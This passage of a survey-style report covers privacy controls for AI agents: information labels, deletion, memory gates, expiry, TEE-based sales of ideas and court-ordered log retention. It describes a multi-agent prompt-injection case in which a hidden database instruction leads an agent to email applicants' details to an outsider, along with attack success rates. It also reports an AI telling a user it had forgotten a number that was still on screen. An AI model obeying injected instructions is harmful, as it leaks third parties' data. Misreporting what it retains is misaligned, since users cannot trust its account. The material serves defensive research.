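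Labels can disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted, but then included the text in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

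In a larger test with five models, such attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own protection. They never succeeded when the agents passed instructions and data separately. Separate instances for Alder and Birch would need the same arrangement wherever they shared a billing or calendar agent.

Other leaks involve information that never had a label. Garby and colleagues give an example, adapted here to the law firm. A public note says that Alder may bid for Mill Road. The agent's program checks Alder's confidential file and crosses out the note if Alder has lost interest. Otherwise it leaves the note alone, and the note keeps its public label. Anyone who knows how the program works can then infer from the unchanged note that Alder is still interested.

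FIDES doesn't stop someone from inferring secrets from which actions an agent took, because blocking all such inferences would prevent the agent from doing almost anything public after reading a secret. Garby and colleagues closed this gap in a small programming language for agents, and proved by computer that untracked information can't escape this way. The proof doesn't rule out someone learning a little from whether a program finishes. An agent they built with the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks, and completed about as many of those tasks as CaMeL did without its data rules.

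Such a proof doesn't help when each input is harmless on its own. Suppose everyone at the firm may see that a surveyor billed Alder for a day's work, that Alder's lawyer took a train to the town where Mill Road is, and that she booked a room to meet the landlord's agent. The conclusion that Alder is about to bid then gets an open label too. Like the secrets in MemJoin, it is more sensitive than any of the facts behind it. To prevent this, someone would have to foresee the combination and restrict one of the facts. Separate instances would work better, provided the firm also divided its calendars and bills by client.

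Labels can also become too strict. Flowsh gives a file the strictest label of everything a command read, even material it read after writing the file. Over the years, more and more of the firm's documents would become readable only by the managing partner. She would get daily requests to release them, and the quickest way to stop these would be to mark whole folders as open to everyone.

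## Controls on retention and deletion

A label has to stay correct for as long as the information exists, so deleting old information saves work as well as reducing risk. Suppose Alder, the supermarket chain in the earlier examples, moves to another law firm and asks the old one to erase its limit of $40 a square foot for Mill Road. The figure may be in all six places where an agent's information can survive, and each needs a different kind of deletion.

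### What deletion requires in each place

| Place | What the firm has to do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Context of a running agent | End the session, or rewind it to before the agent read the figure | Emails and drafts based on the figure |
| Persistent memory | Delete the note, its embedding and any summary that used it | Other notes from which the agent can work out the figure |
| Chat history | Delete every conversation that mentions it | Copies in connected email and files |
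| Tool and audit logs | Remove the entry or wait for it to expire | Entries that the law requires the firm to keep |
| Backups | Wait until newer backups replace them | A deleted note that returns when someone restores an old copy |
| Model weights | Retrain the model without the figure | Traces, if the firm uses a cheaper method |

Most software deletes from one place at a time. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) points out that agents that run for weeks let users delete a memory record or edit a notes file, but neither step changes the state of the running agent. The model has already processed the text and cached the results to avoid reprocessing everything.

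The paper's exact method saves the agent's state as it works. If the agent read Alder's figure at step 900 of 1,000, the software restores the state from just before step 900 and replays the last 101 steps without the figure. If the agent read it at step 10, the software has to replay 991 steps. The paper proves that no exact method can work by replaying fewer steps. Replaying also can't unsend an email.

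Deleted information can return from a connected service. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *What should AI forget?* that Google tells Gemini users they may need to delete the relevant chats and also disconnect the app the information came from. Even a user who deletes everything they can may not remove the information, as Jarin and colleagues found with all five agents they audited.

Backups are awkward to edit, so organisations usually leave deleted records in them until the backups expire. If a firm has encrypted each client's records with a separate key, it can destroy a client's key to make all backup copies of that client's records unreadable at once, provided nobody has backed up the key.

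### Removing a fact from a model's weights

Training on a passage slightly adjusts a huge number of weights, each of which also affects how the model handles other text. The only sure way to remove the passage's effect is to retrain the model without it, which would cost more than any law firm would pay to delete one rent figure. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026) cites estimates that training cost about $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

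Machine unlearning takes less computation than retraining a model without the deleted data, but researchers have sometimes recovered part of the "unlearned" material. A provider can also filter the model's answers, which hides the information from users but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Regulators have occasionally required companies to delete the models themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum delete both the improperly obtained biometric data and the models it had trained on that data.

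Prevention works better. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) describes differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any single record. A firm that adapts a model to Alder's work could also keep the extra training in a separate add-on and delete it when Alder leaves.

Checking whether any of these methods has worked is difficult. Searching an agent's answers for "$40" isn't enough, because an agent that no longer states the figure might still advise a rival to open at $41. *Forgetting Without Restarting* therefore questions the agent in six ways, samples several answers, and compares the agent's actions with those of one that never saw the information. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) tests selective deletion in a modified version of Google's small Gemma 3 model. It adds that a fair test must include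 useful information the model should keep, because otherwise a model that had forgotten everything would pass.

### Gates that stop information entering memory

A gate lets an agent use information for the current task but not save it for later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offer a basic version, called a temporary or incognito chat. Users have to choose it before the conversation starts, but they often realise only afterwards that they have said too much.

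Xu and colleagues designed a gate for this problem. They first surveyed 146 people who had wanted an AI system to forget something, and collected 179 incidents. Some had shared the information because they needed advice about their health or a legal problem. Others had shared it while drunk, upset or short of sleep.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories. Privacy laws already give special treatment to some of these, such as health and political beliefs. Others are less familiar, including negative self-image, tensions with friends or colleagues, and career secrets such as looking for a new job while still employed.

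The FENCE gate protects all 15 categories unless the user switches some off. A small AI model checks each message, and if it finds a protected category, the software keeps the whole conversation out of persistent memory. By default, the conversation also disappears from the user's history after 24 hours. The user can override both decisions.

The model they used, Qwen3.5-9B, missed about 18% of the category labels that human reviewers had given to a set of 1,300 messages, and about 32% of the labels it assigned were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed only 6%, but a slightly higher share of the labels it assigned were wrong. A missed label does not always expose a conversation, since another label may still protect it. Wrongly assigned labels make the agent less useful, because it later lacks information it could have kept.

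Fifteen people then tried the same task with FENCE and with ordinary memory controls. With the ordinary controls, only three found the page for managing memory. Seven asked the AI to forget, delete or stop retaining the information, and two deleted the conversation. One participant asked the AI to forget a phone number and then tested whether it had. The AI said it did not remember, but the number was still on the screen, and the participant did not believe the AI.

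Twelve of the 15 participants found FENCE's handling of memory easier to understand, and ten trusted it more. FENCE did not clearly reduce mental effort. These results are encouraging for the design but are weak evidence of how many people it would help. Even if the 15 had been a random sample of users, the true share who found FENCE easier to understand could be anywhere from 52% to 96%, and they were not, since all of them had previously wanted an AI to forget something. Sessions lasted about an hour and used fictional scenarios, so nobody faced the real consequences of an assistant failing to save something useful.

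Participants also noticed that blocking a whole conversation is crude. One pointed out that a long-running chat may contain months of harmless material. Fiction is another problem, because a novelist may want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic childhood.

The study did not cover copies held by the AI provider. FENCE's prototype sent conversations to Google's Gemini to get replies, and a gate on the prototype's memory could not control what Google kept. In August 2026, Anthropic added a gate to Claude's memory that excludes topics such as health, religion and politics. A law firm would need different categories, because Alder's maximum rent is not about anyone's private life.

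### Expiry, and facts that an agent keeps but does not use

Expiry policies remove information already in memory. The simplest deletes everything after a fixed time. Others are meant to imitate human forgetting by keeping only what seems important.

*Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) describes software that scores each item an agent has stored on four measures: how recently the agent used it, how often, how many other items it connects to, and how much conversation has passed since the agent saved it. Recent use counts for 35% of the score and halves in value every 90 days. The software deletes items that score below 0.10.

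In a single test on a memory of 27,021 items, this policy removed 9.8% of them, and the share of questions that the agent answered correctly fell from 30.0% to 28.4%. The drop could be due to chance, but the true loss could also be as large as 3.8 percentage points. The agent answered most questions wrongly even with its full memory, so the policy might reduce a better agent's accuracy more.

The policy saves storage but protects privacy poorly. Even an unconnected item that nobody uses again would take more than five months to fall below 0.10 on the recency measure alone. Until then, the agent could recall it exactly. A record of a divorce that the user mentions every week would probably never expire.

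Alqithami's system adds a sensitivity score, so it can delete a diagnosis sooner than a favourite restaurant. In 300 simulated runs, he compared six policies, including deleting the oldest items, the least recently used items or a random selection. The overall scores combine privacy with coherence, task completion, recall of social facts and cost, so a high overall score doesn't guarantee that the sensitive items were deleted first.

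Some systems described as forgetting don't delete anything. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes software that separates what an agent stores from what it uses. For example, if a user leaves a job at Acme for one at Beryl, the software hides the Acme record from the model when someone asks where she works, but brings it back when someone asks where she used to work.

On 78 questions about facts that had changed, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna answered 93.59% correctly with the method and 60.26% when the old facts stayed in view. The same model judged the answers, which may have affected both scores. Even with the method, an administrator, a thief or a court can still read the full archive. In Alder's case, the agent would no longer present last year's limit as the current one, but it would still reveal the old limit to anyone who asked.

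### Arrow's information paradox

Software can also forget on command, which jurors and other people can't do. An operator can erase an agent and restart from a copy that never saw the information. This could help with an old problem in selling ideas.

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't tell what an idea is worth without seeing it, but doesn't need to pay after seeing it. NDAs and patents help, but they are expensive to enforce, and a residuals clause weakens an NDA further.

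Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine a pill that erases chosen memories. In their example, a spy wants to sell a list of names to the KGB, which pays first and then checks the list. If the KGB doesn't like it, it takes the pill to forget the list and gets its money back. People have no such pill, but an AI agent could act as the buyer inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

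In this example with invented figures, a chemist offers a pump manufacturer the recipe for a protective coating. Half of such coatings are worth $1 million to the manufacturer and half are worth nothing, and only the chemist knows which kind hers is. She could earn $600,000 from a good coating by herself.

Without seeing the recipe, the manufacturer will pay no more than the average value, $500,000. A chemist with a good coating would refuse that, so only worthless coatings would be for sale and the manufacturer would buy nothing. If its engineer inspects the recipe, the manufacturer can copy it without paying.

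The manufacturer puts $800,000 in escrow and sends an agent into a trusted execution environment (TEE). The chemist checks the proof that the TEE is running the agreed program and then supplies the recipe. If the agent accepts, the TEE releases the recipe to the manufacturer and the money to the chemist. If the agent rejects, the TEE returns the money and erases both the agent and the recipe.

| What happens to a good coating | Manufacturer gains | Chemist gains |
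|---|---|---|
| Nobody inspects it, and there is no sale | $0 | $600,000 |
| An engineer inspects and copies it | $1 million | $0 |
| The agent inspects and buys it | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| The agent rejects it, and the TEE erases the agent | $0 | $600,000 |

The manufacturer now has no reason to cheat by rejecting a good coating, because doing so would leave it with nothing. If the coating is worthless, the agent rejects it and the manufacturer gets its money back.

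Forgetting can also benefit the one who forgets. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, rescaled here to dollars, a shop sells to the same customer on two days, and the most he would pay is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. A shop that remembers the customer charges $30 on the first day. If he buys, it charges $60 on the second day, and otherwise $30 again. He knows this, so he buys on the first day only if the product is worth at least $60 to him. The shop earns an average of $45 over the two days. A shop that can't remember him charges $50 each day and earns an average of $50 in total, because he no longer has a reason to hide his interest. The shop has to convince him that it forgets, and a TEE might do that.

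### NDAI agreements and their limits

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives a full model of the sale of an idea. Both sides send agents into a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the agents bargain over the price after the buyer's agent has seen the invention. If either agent leaves without a deal, the TEE deletes the session.

In the model, the agents split the gain from trading equally. If the inventor could keep a fraction *a* of the invention's value without a deal, her share with a deal is (1 + *a*)/2. The chemist could keep 0.6 of the $1 million without a deal, so her share is 0.8, or $800,000. An inventor with no other way to profit would get half.

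An agent may misjudge an invention, so the buyer caps its agent's budget, and the seller's agent refuses offers that are too low. In one of the paper's examples, inventions are worth between 0 and 1 and the seller receives 60% of the value. The buyer can expect to profit as long as the agent's errors are smaller than 0.4, or 0.6 with a budget cap.

A different approach uses cryptography to prove a single fact about an invention without revealing the rest, but the buyer has to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of someone who buys a machine after seeing proof that it can lift 10,000 pounds, then finds that it is an elephant. An agent that can see the whole invention avoids this mistake.

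TEEs are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long the processor takes or which parts of its memory it uses. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several TEE providers, so that stealing it would require a certain number of them to collude. Suppose each provider has a 50% chance of getting caught and would lose $1 million if the theft came to light. A single provider would find it worthwhile to steal any secret worth more than $1 million. If three had to collude and share the proceeds, the chance that none got caught would fall to 12.5%, and the secret would have to be worth more than $21 million. (The paper gives the chance of detection in two ways, and these figures assume that catching one provider exposes the theft.) The calculation also assumes that the detection chances are independent, but one flaw in a common type of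 processor could expose all three.

Hidden copies are the other main danger. The proof from a TEE identifies the program but doesn't show that it keeps the recipe secret. The program could send out a copy before erasing itself, so someone the chemist trusts has to read the code. The agent can't check this by reading its instructions. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the instructions for the seller's model include an explanation that the TEE keeps the invention secret, but a dishonest buyer could put the same explanation in an ordinary program.

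The agent's decision can also reveal information about the coating. The manufacturer could tell its agent to reject any coating that contains titanium, and learn from the answer whether this one does. One such fact may not matter, but each additional agent could reveal another, so the chemist should limit how many the manufacturer can send.

### Courts and auditors need what privacy rules erase

Deletion can destroy evidence, such as the audit log for an exposed file or a chat log showing that a product did something its maker denies. US companies generally have to keep relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, even if they have promised to delete it.

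This conflict affected many people in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI. The newspaper sued in late 2023, and it and other publishers wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often its answers reproduced their articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users wanted these chats deleted and that many privacy laws gave them that right.

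In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI had not yet said whether it would preserve them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true of some users, but the order also covered people who had deleted a question about a medical symptom.

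OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had listed. A chat deleted that summer may therefore be less private if the user was in Ohio than if they were in Berlin.

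In January 2026, Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chat logs. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang had relied on three safeguards: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the logs. The restriction on use may be the most important, since AI agents have identified people from interviews with the names removed. In March, Wang also told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

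In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege in their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that deletions continued after the May 2025 order. They also allege that OpenAI removed so much from the 20 million logs that they became "unusable". OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright dispute (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

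In May 2025, OpenAI told the court that it had no system for searching a large set of logs for particular content and would have to build one. The publishers say a later deposition showed that it could already run such searches. This matters for future cases because if a company can search its logs, a court can order it to keep only the chats that reproduce a newspaper's articles and let it delete the rest. Otherwise, the court has to choose between keeping everyone's chats and losing the evidence.

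Organisations can reduce the conflict by keeping two kinds of log. One records which agent opened which file and when, and lasts for years. The other holds the full text and expires after a few weeks unless a dispute arises. The first log would be enough to investigate an exposed payroll file, but not to prove what ChatGPT had said to its users, because that evidence was in the full text.

A record of what a privacy control blocked can defeat the control's purpose. Xu and colleagues want users to be able to see which words caused FENCE to block a conversation, but a permanent record of those words would keep a copy of the secret. Recording only the category of information and the time would be safer, but users could then not check whether the software had made a mistake.

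Sealed negotiations raise the same problem. If two competitors' agents met in a TEE to fix prices and then erased the session, an investigator might find only proof of which programs had run. The TEE could keep an encrypted transcript that can be opened only with a court's permission. But the chemist with the coating would then have to trust whoever held the key, and her recipe would remain in the transcript after the manufacturer turned it down.
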